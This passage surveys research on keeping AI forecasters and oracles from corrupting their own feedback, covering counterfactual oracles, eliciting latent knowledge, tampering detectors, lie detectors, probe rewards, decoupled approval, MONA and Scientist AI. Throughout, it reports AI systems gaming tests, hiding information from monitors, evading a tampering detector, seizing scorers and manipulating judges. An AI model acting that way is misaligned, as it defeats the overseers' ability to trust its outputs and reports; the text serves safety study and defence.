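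Programmers could also build the wrong system by accident. A true direct learner has to consider what it would learn about the intended rule along each possible future. A tempting alternative is to have the system form a best guess about the rule from the feedback so far and judge every plan by that guess, but such a system plans as if it will never learn anything more about what its designers want.

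A counterfactual reward function is the one people would have arrived at if the system had followed a fixed, harmless policy. With this approach, designers don't have to describe corrupted feedback. (A counterfactual oracle, by contrast, withholds some of its answers from readers.) The system predicts the results of a plan, estimates the counterfactual reward function, and uses it to score those results. In the grid where a user corrects the reward numbers, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that the reward function would then give reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

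For an oracle with a human judge, the safe policy might be to answer every question with the long-run bankruptcy rate and no reasons. The oracle's real answers would then get the scores the judge would have given them after months of reading the safe policy's answers. Persuading the real judge to prefer short, confident forecasts would not raise the oracle's score.

This works if the judge's standards respond to events in a stable way that the system can learn. It can take a lot of computation, and it discards good influence along with bad. If a truthful answer made the judge realise that "bankrupt" was ambiguous, the judge's improved standard wouldn't count, because the dull answers would never have prompted it.

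### Pressure on the judge for information

Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions still give the system a reason to seek more informative feedback. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for current-reward-function scoring, this is the only reason it has to influence the feedback. The system might therefore ask a helpful question about what "bankrupt" means, or it might resort to the forceful interrogation mentioned earlier.

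The size of the incentive depends on how much the information would improve the oracle's score. Suppose a company has a 0.7 chance of announcing bankruptcy and a 0.5 chance of filing, and the oracle thinks either event is equally likely to be the one that counts. Its best forecast is 0.6, which is 0.1 away from the right answer under either definition and loses 0.01 points per question. Over 999 such questions, finding out is worth about 10 points, and the scoring formula deducts nothing for the judge's distress. A polite question would work just as well if the judge replied, but force becomes useful when the judge is slow or unwilling to answer. Designers can remove most of the incentive by stating their definitions in advance, or by limiting each episode to one question, which cuts the value of the information to 0.01 points.

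The four designs leave different incentives in place:

| Design | Does planting a false outcome pay? | Does swaying the judge's standards pay? | Does extracting the judge's views pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-based rewards | Only if the rule misses it | Possibly | No, if the rule is fixed |
| Belief-based rewards | Only if the rule misreads the belief | Possibly | No, if the rule is fixed |
| Direct learning | Possibly | Not if the designers model feedback correctly | Yes |
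| Counterfactual reward function | Possibly | No, if the estimate is accurate | Yes |

Combining designs can fill some of these gaps. Everitt and colleagues pair belief-based rewards with a system that evaluates possible futures using its current reward function and ignores later changes to it. Under their assumptions, the combined system has no instrumental goal to tamper with the reward function or its input. They also suggest a learning system that ignores future changes to its own learning process. If the learning went wrong, people could switch the system to a fixed reward function, and it would have no reason to resist.

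### Getting a system to report what it knows

Belief-based rewards need a person or program that can read the system's beliefs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this is hard in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people say which predicted videos look good, and the AI chooses actions accordingly. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake.

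If the predictor correctly forecasts the faked video, its internal computation must reflect the tampering somehow. The researchers would add a reporter, a part of the model that uses this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They could train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and says whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, and gives that as its answer. Both reporters give the same answers in the simple cases, because people are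 right about those. They disagree when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when someone most needs the honest answer. In the bankruptcy example, the translator would report the filing, while the simulator would report whatever a reader of the corrupted archive would believe.

Mistakes in the training answers help the human simulator score higher than the direct translator. If people get one case in 100 wrong, the human simulator matches all 100 of their answers and the direct translator only 99. Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras is sensible but may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They would also rather people didn't have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that guards it.

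*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But the training includes no ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate. It might extrapolate to an evaluator who knows the truth, or to one who is very careful but can still be fooled.

### Tests for tampered measurements

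*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies part of this problem experimentally. A companion post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, describes detecting such tampering as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, and probably the most important and tractable one.

Each of the four datasets has several measurements of one fact. In the simplest, short programs simulate robbing a vault that holds a diamond. Three checks test whether the vault contains something shiny, whether it contains something hard, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". A program can steal the diamond and still pass all three by leaving a hard rock behind and rewriting the code that reports shine and contents. None of the trusted examples contain tampering, while some of the untrusted ones do and aren't labeled for the detector.

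The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then searched its internal activity for signs of what was true. One of their best methods used cases where tampering had probably been tried and failed, such as when two checks find a diamond and the third doesn't. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell these cases from trusted ones, then used it on cases where every check was positive.

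This method beat simple baselines on three datasets, though it was far from perfect on one made up of stories about AIs deceiving auditors. It didn't help on the fourth, which asked whether a program that passed all its tests was really correct. Roger and colleagues consider that dataset the closest to a problem developers will soon face, although its basic prediction task was also very hard for the models. The researchers constructed the tampering themselves instead of training an AI to do it. A capable system that tampered only when it was certain to fool every check would leave no failed attempts for the probe to learn from.

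### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Anomaly detection doesn't need failed attempts, because a detector learns what a model's internal activity looks like in ordinary cases and flags whatever looks different. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a question contained names from one set and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained names from another. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from the first set, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both sets.

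AUROC, a common measure of such detectors, is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5. One method averaged 0.94 on a Mistral model but 0.79 on a Llama model of similar size. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection also became harder when the researchers used many names instead of two, which suggests that earlier detectors had partly been recognising a name. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with truth probes generalising reasonably well under limited supervision, but notes that the main challenge is generalising to questions whose answers people can't check.

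The UK's AI Security Institute ran a broader test of whether detectors can identify what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement the model believes to be false. This is hard to test because a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may just be repeating it. The researchers therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning and affected how they did other tasks. One model believed its user was a woman and used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French. When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender.

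On 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Three of them, which relied on internal activity or word probabilities, did much worse on the 13 specially trained models. Their median balanced accuracy, which averages success on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The fourth, an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning, reached 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to confirm the models' beliefs. Confirming a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the researchers could test only on lies that some method can already detect.

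Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other checks. A belief-based reward would need more reliable detectors. It would also train the model against the detector, which these tests didn't do.

A detector may also respond to an answer's wording instead of the belief behind it. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studies a set of questions about hazardous subjects. In most of the lies, the model denies knowing an answer it has been shown to know. Checking only whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without looking inside the model. The paper therefore compares replies that all read "I do not know the answer." On one Llama model, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest.

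To measure the model's knowledge separately from what it said, the researchers recorded its internal activity on questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, with the same scripted denial after each. They averaged the activity for each set and used the difference as a "knowledge direction". It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth. This is evidence that internal activity can reveal something the text doesn't, in at least some models.

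Lie detectors are far from dependable scorers. When Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag 1 percent of the honest answers in each dataset, none caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model. If a detector of forged outcomes did as well as the best of these, and 10 records in 1,000 were forged, it would catch about 5 forgeries and wrongly flag about 10 genuine records.

Other tools describe internal activity in words. An activation oracle answers questions only about another model's internal activity, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned ones can have blind spots for particular concepts. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to turn internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from the text. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction instead of agreement with a person's answers, which removes one reason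 for it to become a human simulator. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), researchers used the method in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so. But the descriptions make false claims about the text the model was reading, and more training doesn't make these errors less frequent.

### Rewards from internal activity

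Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, has come closest so far to a working belief-based reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce false factual claims by Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. One set of probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one, and other probes scored the result. Those scores formed the main part of the training reward.

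The complete system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which improved the text that followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Each reward cost about a ninetieth as much as one from the stronger AI model that had supplied the training labels.

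During training, the reward came from probes applied to the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model. The model being trained therefore couldn't raise its reward by changing how it represented its own beliefs. Similarly, a system that evaluates possible futures with its current predictive model can't gain by altering a later version of that model. The model being trained still wrote the text that the frozen copy processed, so it could in principle have found wording that the probes scored incorrectly.

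Prasad and colleagues trained the probes to recognize false claims by imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched the web to check the original claims. If someone had corrupted the pages it found, its labels would have been wrong, and the probes could have learned to reward the corrupted version.

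## Separating the answer from the process that scores it

Goodfire's model could still affect its own reward through its choice of words. Other designs try to prevent this, either by hiding an answer from everyone until its score is final or by settling the correct answer before the system writes its own.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke planned their counterfactual oracle for the worst case, an extremely capable system that could talk its way out of confinement if the right message reached a person. It works in four steps:

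1. The oracle writes an answer, which software stores out of everyone's sight.
2. A random draw that the oracle can't predict decides whether anyone will ever read the answer.
3. If people are going to read it, the oracle gets a score of zero and its operators shut it down. Only then do they open the answer.
4. If nobody is going to read it, an automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its score.

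Armstrong and O'Rourke call the unread case an erasure, E. If I_E is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and R is the ordinary score, the oracle's reward is

R' = I_E × R

Suppose 1 percent of answers go unread. An honest forecast of 0.7 for the company's bankruptcy scores 0.79 on average if unread and 0 if read, so its expected score is 0.01 × 0.79, or 0.0079. The table compares it with two answers that work by influencing people: a self-fulfilling forecast that bankruptcy is certain, and an exaggerated forecast of 0.95 with reasons so flattering that a human judge would give it full marks.

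| Answer | Expected score if people always read it | Expected score if 1 percent go unread |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast of 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.0079 |
| Forecast of 1 that ruins the company if lenders read it | 1.00 | 0.0070 |
| Forecast of 0.95 that charms the judge | 1.00 | 0.0073 |

In the unread case, the lenders never see the forecast, so the company's chance of failing stays at 0.7 and a forecast of 1 scores only 0.70 on average. The judge is safe for a similar reason. The flattering answer's score is already zero by the time the judge reads it, and the judge's beliefs can't change that score.

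People can still supply the answer used to score the oracle's, as long as they don't see what the oracle wrote. In one entry to *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 call for good questions to put to such oracles, a person answers the question independently when the oracle's answer goes unread, and a program measures how close the oracle came. This would extend the method to questions with no public record. But comparing two pieces of prose takes a more complicated program than subtracting two numbers, and another entrant warned that an oracle might write text that attacks the program.

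Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody reads a forecast, the profits range from 0 to 25. When people do read it, a company's profit becomes 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from unread forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on the forecasts people read stayed well above zero, because it was predicting what the companies would have earned if nobody had read them. For the company in the example, a forecast of 10.5 would come true after people read it, but the training did not push the network toward that number.

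### What the oracle could still gain

The random draw multiplies the value of every plan by 0.01, including a plan to seize the automatic scorer. An oracle that controlled the scorer in the unread case would expect a score of 0.0100 instead of 0.0079. If a failed attempt scores nothing, trying to seize the scorer still raises the expected score when the chance of success is above 79 percent, as it did for an ordinary oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly assume that the automatic system can't be manipulated. The source it consults for the outcome must also be protected from manipulation. The design helps by replacing a human judge, who is hard to secure, with a short program that is easier to isolate.

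The zero given to answers that people read must also be protected from change. If an answer could persuade its readers to go back and change its zero to a 1, a counterfactual oracle would have far more reason to manipulate them than an ordinary oracle. People read 99 answers in 100, so the oracle would raise its expected score by giving up the whole 0.0079 for that chance if the persuasion worked more than 0.8 percent of the time. Ending the episode and shutting the oracle down before anyone reads the answer is meant to prevent this.

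Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) restated the design in ordinary machine-learning terms. The oracle keeps learning while in use, from a random sample of questions whose correct answers could not have been based on its output. Wei Dai at first thought this ruled out both tampering and self-confirming forecasts. Turner objected that a physical machine still computes the score, so making that machine hard to hack raises the same difficulties as confining the oracle.

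Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't favour such hacking. It calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error, using a formula for the error that has no term for breaking into the computer. An oracle that set its own error to zero would stop being updated, but so would a system that tampered with its training in any other way. Christiano therefore saw this as a problem of what the system learns to aim for, which researchers call inner alignment.

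Wei Dai came to accept that the problem was harder than it first looked. As with Cohen and Hutter's magic box, past scores can't show whether an oracle aims for a small true error or for a small number from the grader. Even an oracle that aims for a small true error could get one by changing the correct answer on file. Designers would need what Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that minimises its error while treating the answer on file as something it can't change, even when it can.

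Another participant, Ofer, showed that the learning method matters as well, using the example of a method that scrambles an oracle's parameters whenever the oracle fails a question and otherwise leaves them alone. Over a long run, the oracles that survive are those whose behaviour also leads to success on later questions, although the method never adds up scores across questions. Ofer later agreed that gradient descent doesn't work this way, and Christiano said that most common methods roughly optimise one episode at a time. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, thought training might still produce systems that optimise beyond a single episode, if such systems are simpler or easier to find.

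Wei Dai also listed a danger that would remain however well the grader was protected. An accurate oracle might foresee that a hostile agent will control the record by the time somebody consults it. The best-scoring answer is then whatever that agent will write. The same concern came up in *Contest* about an oracle that predicts a message people will write a week later. If a hostile AI arose during that week, it could write the message, and a chain of weekly oracles could pass back text that a hostile AI wrote much further in the future. One suggested precaution is that whenever an answer goes unread, nobody uses an oracle again until the period covered by that answer's forecast has ended.

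### Asking again, or asking someone else

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think operators would still be tempted to ask a second oracle, perhaps by rewording the question, because they want the answer.

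Two independent companies could cause the same failure without breaking any rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices assuming that nobody will see its own answer but that people will see the other oracle's.

Suppose two oracles forecast earnings for the fictional company that would have earned 6, and investors react to whichever forecast they can see. Each oracle predicts 4.2 plus 60 percent of the other's forecast. Both conditions hold only when both forecasts are 10.5, the self-confirming figure that hiding the answers was supposed to avoid. To prevent this, the companies would have to coordinate, for example by hiding both answers in the same cases.

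### Short lists of answers

People always read the answer of Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, but the oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". As with a two-decimal forecast, this leaves little room for an exploit, though one that worked could still earn the oracle as much reward as before.

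Each episode must cover only one question, because a series of harmless answers could combine into a dangerous one. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 possible answers, and want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask each of two oracles for half of the answer, but the combined message would be 10 bits long. If the designers can't score the first half until they read the second, both oracles could gain by contributing to a harmful message.

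A short list also does little to prevent self-fulfilling answers, such as a stock tip that investors follow. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

### Labels that exist before the answer

For questions about the past, designers can get much of the counterfactual oracle's protection without hiding anything. In supervised training, a program compares the system's answer with a label, the recorded correct answer. As in the *Future-as-Label* training described earlier, an answer can't influence a label that was already final. The system could still tamper with the comparing program or the score it stores.

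The system may behave differently after training, once people use its forecasts. Rubi and Johannes point out that two different systems would do equally well in such training. A *consequence-blind* system chooses its forecast without considering the forecast's effect, while a *consequence-aware* system considers it. In the past data, no forecast affected the outcome, so both would forecast 6 for the company that earned 6. Once investors were reading the forecasts, the consequence-blind system would still forecast 6, but a consequence-aware system that aimed for accuracy would forecast 10.5.

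Rubi and Johannes consider consequence-blindness ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to train for it reliably. Everitt and colleagues were more optimistic, arguing, as described earlier, that a system trained on independent labels keeps acting as though its answers don't affect those labels. Neither group has tested this on a forecaster whose users react to its forecasts.

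The counterfactual oracle narrows the gap between training and use by choosing at random which questions become training data. Wei Dai quotes Christiano's argument that if the system can't predict which questions will be chosen, it can't notice any difference between them and the rest. Training on past questions doesn't guarantee this, since a capable forecaster may recognise old news. Old data also becomes less relevant as the world changes. A suggestion in the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* is to train on settled questions first, then keep the system up to date with a small share of answers to current questions that nobody reads.

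### Rating an answer the system doesn't use

Many questions, such as which of two rescue plans for a company is wiser, have no label, so a judge has to rate the system's proposals. A proposal that takes effect may interfere with the rating. Uesato and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 with decoupled approval. In each round, the system draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. It carries out one and sends the other, called the query, to the judge. Training then uses the judge's rating to make the query more or less likely in future.

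Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 0.8, and a tampering action deserves 0.3 but adds 1 to whatever rating the computer records that round. The system currently chooses each action half the time.

| Training method | Average recorded rating, honest action | Average recorded rating, tampering action |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rates the action the system takes | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| The judge rates an independent query | 1.3 | 0.8 |

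With an independent query, the system tampers in half of all rounds whichever action the judge is rating, so both averages rise by 0.5 and the honest action still has the higher one. Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for corruption that adds the same amount to the rating of every possible query. The added amount cancels out on average, so the average training update is the same as it would be without tampering.

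They admit that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the ratings of queries about themselves. Suppose the tampering action adds 1 only when the judge is rating tampering. If the system tampers in a fraction t of rounds, tampering gets an average rating of 0.3 + t, which exceeds 0.8 once t is above one half. Below that point, training still discourages tampering. This fits the researchers' suspicion that a weaker form of their guarantee might hold while such actions remain rare.

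Decoupled approval faces a more basic difficulty with a question-answering system, because the query is itself an answer that the judge reads. An answer whose wording flatters or misleads the judge raises its own rating and no other, and the proof assumes this doesn't happen. The method protects the judge from what the system does with an answer, such as publishing it or running it as code, but not from the answer's wording.

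Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulated world that stores feedback in the positions of movable blocks. Agents collected small apples worth 1 point each and could unlock a door to reach a large one worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any time.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
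|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that no block could corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows use policy gradients. With Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26 to 12 percent. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from approval itself, because agents trained on approval maximised only the rating of their next action and had no reason to seek out blocks to move. They still tampered when they came across a block, and decoupling removed much of this tampering.

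The agent with the detector learned to move the blocks so little at a time that the detector missed it, an early sign that penalties alone may not be enough. But the test favored approval, because the ratings came from a program that had already learned the task from true rewards, and a human judge would know less. Kumar and colleagues, who built REALab, also say that its feedback is less closely tied to the task than human feedback would be, which makes tampering less likely there than in the real world.

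### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied one-step approval to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training maximises

immediate reward + approval

and ignores whatever later steps earn. The approval is the judge's estimate of how useful the step will be later on, and the judge has to give it without seeing the results.

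A forecaster might write the rule for settling a question before making its forecast. A precise rule scores 0.9 for clarity and gives an expected forecast score of 0.79, for a total of 1.69. A loose rule, under which almost any missed payment counts as bankruptcy, scores only 0.8 for clarity, but the forecaster can then predict "yes" and score 1.00, for a total of 1.80. Ordinary training over both steps therefore favours the loose rule. MONA trains the first step on the clarity score alone, so it favours the precise rule.

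Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA system has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It can still gain by controlling its present reward and approval, for instance by misleading the judge about what its current step will lead to.

The MONA paper describes experiments in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them. The model was rewarded for the tests' correctness but not their thoroughness. Ordinary training produced tests that all had the same correct output, so trivial code could pass them. The model's measured score rose, but its code did badly on hidden tests. With the same rewards, MONA produced a lower measured score and better code. Models tried the trick during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

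The second setting used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality, with a monitor checking the rewrite, and then decide from the rewritten text alone. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances as healthy but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never objected. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and its performance held up when the researchers changed only the nationality.

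In the third setting, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored with both, but the fully myopic agent did not.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as approval for the rewritten application. The model being trained again learned to hint at nationality, this time to the frozen copy. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the judge, and the judge can be wrong.

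MONA adds nothing for an oracle that answers one question in a single step, because that oracle is already myopic. Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't solve flattery. In their programming task, the model could also have cheated within one step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. They advise designers to make each step as large as the judge can evaluate accurately, so MONA is less useful for answers that are too complex to check.

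### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* extends the separation from single answers to all of training. Its Scientist AI would learn from a fixed dataset. A requirement called consequence-invariance forbids any training signal that rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of the effects its answers have once people use them. Developers couldn't choose between two saved versions by comparing their errors after release, but they could record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run.

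*The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account by LawZero, which is developing the design, illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and can make a prediction of defeat come true by throwing the game. A predictor whose answers are compared only with a fixed set of past data during training gets no credit for making its predictions come true. It can still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked.

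The formal definition uses symmetry. In one example, a quantity drifts left or right at random, and published forecasts can nudge it. If the system's starting assumptions treat the future and its mirror image as equally likely, training must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. Training therefore can't favour a predictor that steers the quantity towards a point on the right over one that steers it equally far to the left. The paper acknowledges that the rule doesn't exclude steering towards the exact centre, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. It also says the requirement is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

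The safety argument adds a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, its answers would raise the risk above a set limit. The main theorem is

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All the predictors that training could start from are sorted into groups of predictors with similar error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the theorem would rule out nothing.

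The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the main question is whether C and R are small, which the paper argues for but does not measure. It argues that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In its example, a chatbot harms 100 people through 100 conversation turns each, and the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If each misjudgement had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all of them would be 1 in 10^20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper calls the number illustrative. The number could be badly misleading, because a single mistaken belief about one kind of conversation might cause thousands of misjudgements.

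The argument is also weaker against small acts of tampering. It covers harms that a single bad prediction is unlikely to cause, but one well-placed answer might get a clerk to change a record. It assumes that the guardrail would work if the predictor were perfectly honest, that the data contains enough evidence to recognise the danger, and that nobody has chosen the data to produce a harmful predictor. It does not address human misuse or interactions between several predictors.

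The paper answers several objections, including that any sufficiently capable predictor will learn to steer the world because a controlled world is easier to predict. It replies that steering can't reduce the predictor's error on data that is already fixed. This is convincing about what training rewards, but it doesn't resolve Hubinger's worry that training could produce a system with aims it never rewarded. For that, the paper relies on its claim that such predictors are rare and that there is no particular reason training would find them.

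Another objection is that some forecasts are self-fulfilling, so several answers could each turn out to be right. The predictor would estimate the consequences of releasing each one, and separate code would choose between them using published, audited criteria, perhaps the lowest risk of harm. People would then at least know how the choice was made and could change it.

Another objection is that a predictor might not report everything it has learned, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. The design requires the predictor to support its forecasts with explicit statements and assign each statement a probability, so a misleading chain of reasons should contain inconsistencies that training penalises. The paper accepts that this can't elicit knowledge the predictor is unable to put into words.

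### What the separation costs

Hiding answers makes feedback scarce. The table assumes 10,000 bankruptcy questions a year and the rate of roughly 0.3 percent in the collection of annual reports described earlier:

| Share of answers that nobody reads | Scored answers | Bankruptcies among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 16 |

At 1 percent, the oracle would typically wait about three years to learn from a single bankruptcy. At 10 percent it would learn faster, but its users would lose one answer in ten and couldn't safely ask again. Another problem, raised in *problems with counterfactual oracles*, is that a learning system gets a zero for every answer people read, good or bad, and all these uninformative scores could confuse it. Skipping the training update whenever people read the answer would solve this.

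Training on settled questions avoids the shortage, since all 10,000 answers could count. Decoupled approval and MONA also give feedback at every step, but they depend on a judge who can tell in advance which steps are good. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts until after the game. A judge would probably have disapproved of it, so MONA would have struggled to teach it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

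Separation also rules out some questions. A counterfactual oracle can predict whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment whenever the answer goes unread. Its forecasts describe what happens when nobody reads them, so they are of little help to a lender who wants to know what will happen after acting on one. In *Contest*, Armstrong suggests a partial workaround for a funder choosing among many research teams. The funder promises that if the answer goes unread, they will pay two teams picked at random and compare the results after a year. The oracle then names the team it predicts would do best in such comparisons. This works, but the funder has to be willing to spend a year's money on random teams.

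Setting labels in advance doesn't correct errors already in the record, and the system will learn those too. Scientist AI has a partial defence, because it would store most sources as claims. It would record "The database lists no filing" as a fact about the database, and the predictor would weigh that against court records and news reports. It would still store direct measurements as facts, so a falsified measurement could mislead it.

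The falsehood may even come from an earlier version of the same system. Suppose last year's oracle frightened lenders away from a sound company, which then failed. This year's training data correctly lists the bankruptcy, and a model trained on it may learn that companies with similar accounts are likely to fail.
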